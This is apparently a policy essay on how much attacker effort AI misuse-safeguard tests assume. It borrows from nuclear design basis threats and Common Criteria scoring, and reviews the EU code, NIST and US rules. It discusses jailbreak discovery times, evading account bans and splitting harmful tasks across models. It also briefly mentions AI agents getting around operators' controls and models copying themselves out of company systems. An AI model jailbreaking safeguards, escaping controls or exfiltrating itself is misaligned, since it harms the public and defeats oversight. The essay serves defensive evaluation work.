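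Attackers can also use a minor jailbreak to learn something about what the classifier will and won't block, and a skilled person might use that knowledge to look for a more serious jailbreak. Anthropic's scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with others that are still unfixed. But assessors can apply this rule only to jailbreaks they know about, and a state-backed attacker would not report its own.

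To judge the safeguard, readers would need to know how much effort went into each finding as well as its rating. A safeguard with ten CJS-0 jailbreaks could easily be weaker than one with a single CJS-2, despite their lower ratings, if each of the ten took an afternoon and nobody tried to develop them further, while the CJS-2 was the best a team of experts could manage in 1,000 hours.

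## How nuclear security and Common Criteria fix the attacker

Developers use a jailbreak rating to judge how serious a bypass is after someone has found it. Nuclear regulators instead define the attacker first, and plant owners then build defences that can beat that attacker. Evaluators who work under the Common Criteria standard for IT security use parts of both approaches. They agree in advance how strong an attacker a product must resist, then score the effort behind every attack they find.

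### The attacker in US nuclear rules

A design basis threat is the officially defined attacker that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979 and expects facilities to defend against them "with high assurance". The current rule is 10 CFR 73.1, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Purpose and scope*. It covers attackers with two goals, sabotage that releases radioactive material and theft of material that could go into a weapon. For both, it lists much the same abilities:

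- well-trained, dedicated people, some with military skills, who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to attack
- one group or several, coming through one entrance or many
- a knowledgeable insider, who may only pass on information or may open doors and join the fighting
- automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents
- vehicles on land and water, including vehicle bombs
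- a cyber attack.

The list covers the adversary's goal, skills, knowledge, equipment and helpers, which is most of what an adversary model needs. It gives no numbers, and its entry for cyber attack is no longer than the one above.

The NRC has expanded its defined threat since the 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and the size of the bomb. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider 12 factors in a further revision, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The resulting rule covers attacks by land, water and internet but not by air, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

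### How a government chooses the attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to define the attacker in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (IAEA, 2021). The state is responsible for the definition. Plant operators can comment on cost and practicality, but a government authority makes the final decision.

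Intelligence agencies, police, the military and the nuclear regulator first assess who might attack. They record each adversary's motives, persistence, numbers, weapons, computer skills, funding and chances of recruiting an insider. The responsible authority then turns this assessment into a design basis threat in five steps.

1. It screens out adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm or have no apparent wish to. It must not drop one merely because existing defences would stop them, since an operator might later remove those defences.
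2. It groups the rest into types and gives each type a credible combination of abilities. Adding together the most extreme abilities of different groups would produce an attacker who does not exist.
3. It adjusts the result for policy. Caution usually makes the assumed attacker stronger, while weighing costs and benefits may make the attacker weaker.
4. It tailors the attacker to a particular facility or activity.
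5. It takes comments and settles the final text.

The first two steps would help an AI developer too. A company breaks the rule in step one if it leaves skilled biologists out of its adversary model because its classifiers already block them. Step two is a fair test of the composite attacker from the argument about shared jailbreaks, who combines the best hobbyist's jailbreak with the intentions of the most malicious person who reads it. That combination is credible because people publish jailbreaks. An attacker who has a spy agency's budget but is as hard to detect as a lone novice is much less credible.

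The definition describes the attackers and their abilities but doesn't specify how they would attack. Each operator works with the regulator to write attack scenarios for its own site, covering likely routes, how long each barrier would delay the attackers and how likely the sensors are to detect them. For less dangerous material, the IAEA allows a simpler method in which the regulator doesn't share the threat definition with operators, but works out which measures would stop the attackers and orders operators to install them. Operators need less expertise under this method, but the defence isn't designed for their particular site.

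### What stays secret

The NRC sends operators a more detailed description of the attacker than the public rule contains. The number of attackers, their weapons and the size of the bomb are secret, as are the plants' security plans and the results of mock attacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had to leave such details out of the public version of its review *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

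Some details of design basis threats become public despite the secrecy. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes it as well known that the assumed attacking force in the 1990s was three people, with one insider who supplied information but did not take part in the assault. Anyone planning an attack would have learned from this that adding a fourth person would exceed what the plant had to withstand. The IAEA therefore recommends treating a design basis threat as sensitive information.

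GAO noted that secrecy made it hard for the NRC to reassure people who doubted that plants were safe. But the NRC knows the figures and tests plants against them. An independent body could test AI safeguards the same way if OpenAI told it how many hours it means by "considerable time and effort".

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests the defences with force-on-force inspections. GAO described how these worked in 2005 and 2006. A professional team played the attackers and tried to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment they would have to destroy to cause a serious release. An inspection typically included three mock attacks over three days and about 350 hours of work on site. The NRC had just increased the frequency from once every eight years to once every three, and had introduced laser equipment to simulate gunfire.

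The mock attackers could use only the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat. This makes a loss easy to interpret, because the plant was required to beat that attacker, but a win provides no evidence about how the plant would do against a larger team. The NRC had recently approved a partial remedy by letting a plant that clearly won its first two mock attacks volunteer to face a stronger opponent in the third. AI testers could do something similar with little extra effort. They could first test a safeguard against the attacker the developer has specified, then add accounts, hours or inside information until it fails, which would show the developer how much margin the safeguard has.

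GAO staff watched three inspections. At one site, they thought the guards' ability to defeat the attackers was "at best questionable". They also saw a lapse that might have let guards learn about a planned attack and so perform better. An AI developer that knows which jailbreaks a tester will use has the same advantage, which is why MLCommons withholds its exact attacks.

The exercises didn't directly test the police or other outside forces, so a plant's result covered only part of its defence. Tests of an AI model have a similar gap when they leave out account bans and human investigators.

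### Enemy states and other threats beyond the design basis

US regulations do not require a company applying for a nuclear reactor licence to provide measures specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, 1967). NRC officials told GAO that the concern at the time was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The exclusion is still in force, and 10 CFR 53.110, *Attacks and destructive acts*, repeats it in a newer set of reactor rules.

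When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2003, it limited what plants must defend against by arguing that a private security force cannot reasonably be expected to defeat some threats, such as an attack from the air. It did not use the words "or other person" to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda, although those words could be read to cover a terrorist group.

The IAEA divides responsibility for stopping attackers by their capability rather than their identity. It advises each state to set a level of capability above which the government has the main responsibility. Threats above that level are "beyond the design basis". The government must still plan its own response to them and coordinate it with the operator's, and the operator may still have to help protect the site or limit the damage.

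Capability is a better basis than identity for defining the attacker in tests of AI safeguards, whether or not those safeguards should have to withstand state-backed attackers. GTG-1002, a group Anthropic considers state-sponsored, relied on ordinary hacking software and a cover story. A rule that excused developers from stopping states would have excused this failure, even though a criminal gang could have used the same method. A limit based on capability would still require developers to stop that method.

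Both nuclear rules also assume that someone else will deal with the attackers the operator cannot stop. A government can send soldiers to a reactor or intercept an aircraft, but it has no equivalent way to block a foreign intelligence service from using a chatbot. It can warn the developer about a front company, prosecute people within its reach and help likely victims prepare, but most of these measures depend on someone noticing the misuse. An AI developer that declares state attackers beyond its design basis should therefore say which body has agreed to deal with them.

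### Did industry costs shape the threat?

GAO judged the process behind the 2003 revision "generally logical and well defined". NRC staff based the number of attackers on the size of most known terrorist cells, reasoning that a larger group would be more likely to be caught before it struck. They based the vehicle bomb on bombs that terrorists had used. The largest in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT.

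GAO criticized how the NRC staff revised their first draft after showing it to the nuclear industry and other interested parties. The industry argued that some weapons in the draft were prohibitively expensive to defend against, and that defending against others was the government's responsibility because they were weapons of an enemy of the United States. After receiving comments, the staff removed certain weapons and decided against including a larger vehicle bomb. GAO concluded that the process "created the appearance" that the NRC had based its decisions on what the industry considered feasible instead of on the terrorist threat.

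NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. They said they had since changed the process to separate threat analysis further from discussions with interested parties.

The commissioners who head the NRC made further cuts, removing two weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant and reducing the weight of equipment and explosives that each attacker could carry. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what a private guard force can reasonably handle, but complained that they had no written criteria for deciding this. Officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. That is true, but it does not answer the complaint, because unrestricted discretion made the decisions impossible to review.

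In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian went further, telling Congress on behalf of a watchdog group that the review detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. GAO's public report shows only that staff changed their recommendations after the industry objected, which could reflect either pressure or a good argument. The industry had considerable money at stake. Its trade association put the cost of security improvements since September 2001 at more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

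Cost is a legitimate factor in the decision, and the IAEA's third step allows for it. But when the same people assess the threat and negotiate the cost, readers can't tell whether a weapon was left out of the threat description because terrorists are unlikely to have it or because defending against it would be expensive. GAO recommended that a different NRC office collect the industry's views and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria.

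This criticism applies more strongly to AI companies than to nuclear operators, who could only lobby the body that defined the attacker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each define the attacker in their own safety frameworks and pay for the safeguards that definition requires. They could at least publish descriptions of both the attackers they consider credible and the attackers they have chosen to stop, and explain why the two differ.

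### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria use a score called attack potential for how much effort an attack takes. Their *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) explains in an annex how evaluators should use it. Evaluators look for weaknesses in a product, test whether they can exploit them and rate each successful attack on five factors. The official points are as follows.

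| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
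| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares with partners under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few people know "critical" information. The window of opportunity is how long an attacker needs access to the product and how many samples of it they need. Easy access means less than a day and fewer than ten samples.

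The evaluator adds up the points, and the total falls into one of five bands. The bands correspond to five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A product meets a level only if the evaluator finds no workable attack within the band it is supposed to resist.

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
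| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

The first two levels both require resistance to Basic attackers. At the first, the evaluator only searches public sources for known weaknesses, much like a tester with a static attack set. From the second level up, the evaluator also studies the product's design. Buyers usually see these requirements as part of a broader Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL). EAL1 to EAL3 require resistance to Basic attackers, EAL4 to Enhanced-Basic, EAL5 to Moderate, and EAL6 and EAL7 to High.

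The bands rate attacks, so their names are misleading if read as kinds of people. An expert who succeeds within a day scores 6 for expertise and nothing for time, so the attack may need only Basic potential. A layman who succeeds after seven months scores 19 for time alone, which makes the attack Moderate. A product certified as resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers must therefore stop the expert but need not stop the layman. A tester who replaced "novice" with "Basic attacker" would make the test much harder, because a Basic attacker can be an expert.

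### Scoring a six-hour jailbreak

Suppose an expert finds a universal jailbreak in six hours, the time AISI needed for GPT-5.5, using public knowledge, ordinary equipment and easy access. The score is

0 (time) + 6 (expertise) + 0 (knowledge) + 1 (access) + 0 (equipment) = 7

The attack falls in the Basic band, so a product with this weakness would fail even AVA_VAN.1 once the evaluator knew about it. In a comparison of scoring schemes, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, gives 1 point for any time under a week. That would raise the total to 8 but leave the band unchanged.

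Several of these choices are debatable, and a total of 7 is only three points below the next band.

| Change to the example | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|
| The attack needs experts in two fields | 9 | Basic |
| The attacker needs restricted knowledge | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Access is moderately difficult | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
| The attacker needs specialised equipment | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
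| The attacker needs sensitive knowledge | 14 | Moderate |

Expertise affects the score less than one might expect. Requiring both a skilled jailbreaker and a trained virologist adds only two points.

Knowledge of the product is harder to score. AISI's testers of GPT-5.6 Sol had inside information about its safeguards. That information deserves several points if a real attacker would need it. If an attacker could succeed without it by working longer, the evaluator should instead score the extra time, which nobody has measured. Smartcard evaluators face a similar problem when they practise on chips whose secrets they already know. Guidance published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a section on these "open samples" and how to calculate the attack potential when evaluators have used them.

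The access rating depends on account bans. Opening an account is easy, but an attacker who loses a dozen accounts to bans before succeeding has arguably used more than ten samples, which makes access moderate. The standard was written for devices, so an evaluator would first have to decide whether an account counts as a sample.

It is also unclear when the attack ends. Finding the jailbreak takes six hours, but a novice who needs sixty answers and can use three a day needs access for another twenty days. Counting those days gives 4 points for time and 4 for access. With the expert's 6 points, the total is 14, which is Moderate. The same jailbreak can therefore fall into any of three bands, even when the table is read correctly.

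The time scale is also too coarse for current AI safeguards. AISI's experts took ten minutes to jailbreak one system and seven hours to jailbreak another six months later, yet both attacks score zero for time. A developer could therefore make jailbreaks take forty times as long to find without earning any points.

### Finding an attack and using it

Smartcard evaluators score an attack in two stages. Identification covers devising the attack and showing that it works on one card. Exploitation covers repeating it on another card with the instructions already written. The GlobalPlatform comparison gives these ranges for three of the factors.

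| Factor | General method | Smartcards, identification | Smartcards, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) to 10 (over four months) |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

Time earns more points in exploitation, which makes sense because a thief has to repeat the work for every card. Four months of research is needed only once, but four months of work per card would make most criminal businesses unviable. An evaluator can also mark exploitation as "not practical" if it would take too long to be useful.

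Finding a jailbreak may take an expert days, while using it may take a layman a few minutes and no inside knowledge. On the smartcard scale, such a jailbreak would get no exploitation points for expertise or knowledge and at most 3 for time. Evaluators add the scores for finding and exploiting an attack, so a high score for the first can offset a low score for the second. That suits a bank card, where each theft usually requires physical access to another card. But once a jailbreak is published, the total reflects only the effort of the person who found it, since people who copy it need only the effort measured by the exploitation score. AI testers who adopt the scheme should report the two scores separately instead of adding them.

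GlobalPlatform lists related problems with rating connected devices. It calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and says remote attacks generally matter much more than physical ones. It also says that current methods do not really cover attacks made up of several parts. Splitting a harmful task between two models is an attack of this kind, and each model could pass its own evaluation.

### Retries, patches and missing history

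Nuclear security depends on attackers having few chances. If a guard force would defeat 95% of the attacks in its design basis threat and faces one such attack in twenty years, the chance of a successful attack in that time is 5%. A misuse safeguard that also stops 95% of attempts will fail about five times against one person who makes 100 attempts in an afternoon. People who attack a reactor and fail will probably be killed or imprisoned, whereas a blocked user loses at most an account.

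An AI design basis threat would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and accounts as firmly as the nuclear one fixes the number of attackers. The Common Criteria's methodology already has a similar check for passwords: if a developer claims that attackers can make only a certain number of guesses per minute, the evaluator is supposed to confirm that number independently. Someone testing AI safeguards could likewise check how many blocked requests trigger the promised ban.

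AI safeguards can also change too quickly for the review schedules used in nuclear security. The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, and the NRC's mock attacks took place every three years. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and began rolling out its successor in September, and developers can change a classifier between model releases. A certificate for one version of a safeguard may be out of date within a week. GlobalPlatform draws the same contrast in its own industry between smartcards, which makers often cannot update, and connected devices, which get regular patches.

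This objection applies more strongly to the test than to the definition of the attacker. A developer can keep the same definition for a year and rerun the test after every significant change. The definition also goes out of date, because a better open-weight model gives everyone more capable help. For sudden changes, the IAEA suggests that governments agree on higher threat levels in advance, each with extra security measures that operators must take at once, without waiting for a full review. An AI developer could similarly decide in advance to respond to a published universal jailbreak with stricter classifiers or tighter access until the developer has a fix.

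Nuclear security also had limited evidence from past attacks. NRC staff could look up the size of terrorist cells and truck bombs, while nobody has a comparable record of novices using AI to make biological weapons. But GAO found that intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants was very limited, so the staff had to reason from attacks on other targets, mostly abroad, and decide which would carry over. The IAEA treats too much uncertainty as a reason to consider a design basis threat for sites where the possible harm is lower. For hacking, AI developers have better evidence than the NRC did, including the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic analysed. For biology, they would have to rely mainly on judgement and say so.

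### A proposal to borrow from cybersecurity

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, considered what AI developers could learn from nuclear power. They focused more on defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection, than on defining an attacker. They found its general principles useful but advised against copying the nuclear model directly, because reactors come in a few well-understood designs and fail in a limited number of ways, while AI systems change quickly and can fail in many. They also noted that AI developers face a wide range of adversaries who actively look for weak points, whereas the threat in many other fields is more static.

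They recommended cybersecurity as the closer model. One of their three approaches starts from attackers' methods. It would expand MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, and add a restricted-access catalogue of ways to use AI to harm others.

Such catalogues are easier to update than a design basis threat, because a new technique only requires a new entry. But they do not specify which attacker a safeguard must stop, since a hobbyist and an intelligence service may use the same technique with very different persistence. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, the number of catalogued techniques an attacker used only weakly indicated how dangerous the case was. A tester who works from a catalogue still has to decide how many hours, accounts and experts to allow for each technique.

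## What AI standards and regulation say about the attacker

Most AI rules let the developer decide how many hours, accounts and experts testers should assume an attacker has. The main exception is a European definition of an attacker who wants to steal a copy of a model, which doesn't cover customers who want to misuse one. A regulator could set these assumptions for testers, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells nuclear plants which attackers they must be able to defend against.

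NIST's draft guidance on misuse distinguishes "unauthorized access" from "unauthorized use." The first means breaking into a system without permission to use it, and the second means misusing legitimate access, for example by jailbreaking a model. The difference is easy to miss because rules on both subjects refer to threat actors and red teams.

### The EU code

The most detailed official text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act calls models with systemic risk. The chairs who drafted the chapter said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

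Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties are mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can sign and follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's list of signatories does not include Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

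The chapter refers to misusers most explicitly in Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the scenario involves a criminal group that can retrain a model and connect it to hacking tools, a developer who tests only with simple chat prompts has not met this requirement.

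However, developers write the scenarios themselves, so they also choose the actor they have to match. The code limits what they can gain by choosing a weak actor, because developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation whichever actor they choose. The glossary defines this as going beyond best practice.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published tests of eight developers with this appendix. It records, for instance, whether a developer varied the computing power available to the model, or counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. These details indicate how hard the testers worked, but a reader can't judge whether that effort matched a particular attacker's unless the developer also describes the attacker.

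Skill at elicitation also differs from skill at jailbreaking. Under the code, evaluators get access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. A team could elicit as much from that version as an expert misuser would, without learning how long the misuser would need to get past the safeguards on the public version.

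### Robustness without a named attacker

Measure 5.1 of the code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer releases the model. A company that publishes its model's weights therefore has to consider fine-tuning attacks, while one that offers only a chat service can concentrate on jailbreaks. The measure does not specify who applies the pressure or for how long.

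Appendix 3.3 adds that developers must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more they rely on it to justify a release, again with state-of-the-art techniques. They must also consider whether anyone has already got past the safeguard and how likely it is to become less effective.

Under this wording, a developer would struggle to defend a test that used only old, published jailbreaks, especially after Nasr and colleagues showed how much more an adaptive search can find. But the wording doesn't specify a number of hours, accounts or attempts, so a test could use state-of-the-art techniques with either ten hours of expert work or a thousand.

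The word "sufficiently" does not specify the attacker either. Safeguards are sufficient if they keep the risk acceptable, and each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Those criteria must include a safety margin for people getting past the safeguards, and how wide it needs to be depends on which people the developer has in mind.

### A precise definition of the thief

The same chapter is much more specific about theft. Measure 6.1 requires each developer to set a security goal that names the threat actors its defences should stop. The list must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as attackers who:

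- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation
- already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks
- have no existing access to the target organisation.

The team size, time and budget match those of RAND's OC3, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars. The code defines "including" as introducing a required minimum, so a developer cannot leave these attackers out. The list does not name state-backed teams, so a developer has to add them only if it counts them among the "other expected threat actors" that the measure also mentions. Insiders can be people or AI models, since a model might copy itself out of the company's systems.

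Samwald and colleagues showed that a code can define an attacker in numbers, but they did so only for security. Their chapter also exempts developers from protecting a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. It has no such exemption for misuse safeguards, although a misuser could also download the more capable model. Developers can still consider rival models when they estimate the risk.

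### What the code asks of the testers

The code also sets clearer expectations for testers than for the misusers they represent. Evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field being misused. The code suggests qualifications such as a PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. A team of biologists and machine-learning researchers could meet this standard even if none had ever jailbroken a model.

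Teams must also have enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is about 160 hours for each full-time tester, far more than the six hours AISI's experts needed to jailbreak GPT-5.5. But the 20 days also cover designing the evaluation, fixing software faults and analysing the results, so a team could spend nearly all of its time on those tasks and only briefly attempt a jailbreak.

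Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to or safer than one already evaluated this way, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. After launch, developers must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This protects testers who assume a stronger attacker than the developer did.

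The developer's report to the EU's AI Office on each model must describe the safeguards, their limitations, and the testers' access and resources. It must also state the security goal, including which thieves the developer has planned for. The developer is not explicitly required to describe the attacker assumed in the safeguard tests. The AI Office could request this description without changing the code's substance, since a developer can hardly explain why its safeguards are "sufficiently robust" without assuming some attacker.

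### NIST's draft

NIST's second public draft, from January 2025, gives more direct guidance on describing the misuser. For each threat profile, the developer identifies the actor, the sequence of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the harm itself. The developer also considers how many such actors there may be, how motivated and capable they are, and what other tools they have. It then records why it thinks the list of profiles is broad enough.

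NIST recommends that developers consider every level of access an attacker might have when red-teaming, from a restricted service to the model's code and parameters, and find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. Of NIST's red-teaming recommendations, this one could improve test reports most. A developer could report, for example, that a safeguard held against ordinary customers but failed against people who could retrain the model, which is more useful than reporting only a pass or a fail.

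Testers often make tests safer by replacing a dangerous task with a harmless one. NIST also says the substitute should be at least as easy as the real task. Otherwise, a red team might fail at the substitute even though an attacker would succeed at the real task.

The draft suggests that developers document the red team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. Anyone with those records could reconstruct most of the adversary model. But the guidance is voluntary, it sets no minimum for any of these attributes, and no agency checks whether developers follow it. Developers may also keep the records internal.

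### The 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary scheme, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

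The benchmark measures what a model can do, and the order does not call for tests of whether safeguards would stop a misuser. The order mentions people who misuse AI only in a separate section, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting those who use it to break into computers. The scheme also leaves out biology and chemistry, where companies most often assume the attacker is a novice.

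The testing framework that followed might contain an adversary model, but the public cannot check. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced the finished framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, its metrics or a start date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

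The framework could be secret and still be sound. The NRC's design basis threat is also partly secret, but GAO has audited it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for lacking a similar outside check, because the NSA helps set the threshold and then judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already work with classified material, so they could also check which attacker a secret test assumes.

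Other recent federal efforts focus on models that act without instructions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for when AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. Six companies have also signed a White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The controls described so far are meant to stop models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. The auditors are to monitor "model safety", which could include misuse, but the announcement does not mention jailbreaks or the people who use them.

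### State law and security standards

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, and uses third parties to judge whether its measures work. The risks listed in the law include a model giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law doesn't specify who receives that assistance, so a developer can comply without stating whether its testers imagined a student or a weapons scientist. The developer must follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. New York later amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely.

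AI cybersecurity standards mostly concern people who attack the system. The UK's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) calls for developers and operators to model threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. It also recommends using independent security testers. ETSI, a European standards body, based its AI security standard on the code. Neither document specifies the attacker's budget, number of accounts or jailbreaking skill.

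CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies drafting standards for the AI Act, have a similar focus in their cybersecurity work. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change how the system behaves. That description is a poor fit for a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot, because the customer is an authorised user. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI in general and leaves the organisation to identify its own risks.

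The table separates the parts of the EU code because they treat the attacker so differently.

| Text | Attacker covered | Who specifies the attacker | Attributes named | Minimum | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, capability tests | Misuser | Developer, through its scenarios | Skill at elicitation | State-of-the-art techniques | Outside evaluators and the AI Office |
| EU code, safeguards | Misuser | Nobody is required to | Jailbreaking and retraining, as examples | State-of-the-art techniques, but no hours, accounts or budget | Outside evaluators and the AI Office |
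| EU code, security | Thief or insider | The code, with additions by the developer | Team size, experience, time, budget, infrastructure, access | Ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million | AI Office, with outside reviews where needed |
| NIST draft | Both | Developer | Motivation, expertise, resources, time, knowledge, access | None | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14409 | None named for tests | Nobody, in the public text | None | None for attackers; the threshold for models is classified | NSA |
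| California law | Both, in general terms | Nobody is required to | None | None | State attorney general |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Mainly people who attack the system | Developers and operators | Types of attack | None | Independent testers recommended |

### Leaving the choice to developers

There are good reasons for laws not to define a single type of attacker. Someone planning to make a pathogen may need dozens of answers over several months, while a cyberattack by an AI agent may need only one successful jailbreak. Developers also release models in different ways, and a limit on accounts doesn't apply to a model that people run on their own computers.

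The Software & Information Industry Association, a US trade group, objected in its comments that NIST's first draft treated dual-use models as if they were all alike. It also wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if there is no technical guidance yet on how to carry them out. Clymer and colleagues call their own risk model a toy, so the concern about measurement is fair.

A fixed description of the attacker may go out of date as open-weight models improve. Developers can revise their own assumptions in a week, but changing an official code may take many months.

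### Setting a minimum

The main danger of letting developers choose the attacker is that they can make a safeguard look stronger by choosing a weaker one. Suppose an expert has a 1% chance per hour of jailbreaking company A's model and a 3% chance per hour of jailbreaking company B's. If company A pays for 200 hours of testing and company B pays for three, the expert is more likely to jailbreak A's model during testing, even though B's is easier to jailbreak.

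| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a jailbreak per hour | 1% | 3% |
| Hours each company chose | 200 | 3 |
| Chance that its own test finds a jailbreak | 87% | 9% |
| Chance if both test for 50 hours | 39% | 78% |

Company B will probably report that nobody found a jailbreak, although its model is easier to break. The EU code's requirement on technique would not reveal this difference, because both companies could use the same state-of-the-art techniques. Requiring both red teams to work the same number of hours would reveal it, at least if the teams were equally skilled.

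Most objections to specifying a single attacker are weaker against a rule that sets a minimum attacker for each field. Such a rule could assume a novice with a shared jailbreak for biology and a small criminal group for hacking, and developers could add stronger attackers. It could also specify the attacker's effort even though harm is hard to estimate, because testers can count hours and accounts without knowing how many attacks the safeguards would prevent. Regulators could review the minimum every year to keep its assumptions current.

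Cost is a more serious objection. If the EU applied its definition of a thief to misuse, a test could cost up to €1 million and take about as many hours as Anthropic's first bounty programme. That is possible for a major launch, but few companies could repeat it for every classifier update. A rule could require the full test once a year and a much shorter one after each significant change. The rule would also have to specify jailbreaking skill, subject expertise and the number of accounts, because the ten professionals in the EU's definition are experts only in cybersecurity.

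Companies may also aim only to meet the minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations around the world, so a weak minimum could spread. Passing would then mean little, as with FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. The new jailbreak rating scales don't solve this problem, because assessors apply them only after someone has found a bypass.

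Regulators could reduce this problem by asking developers to test against a stronger attacker after meeting the minimum, as the NRC let some nuclear plants do in mock attacks, and to report where the test stopped. Company B would then have to test for the full 50 hours, and if its safeguard survived, buyers could see whether the company had tried a stronger attacker. In its principles, the AI Security Institute already calls it valuable for developers to name the threat actors they considered. Making this compulsory, even without setting any numbers, would at least let readers see which companies had chosen a weak attacker.
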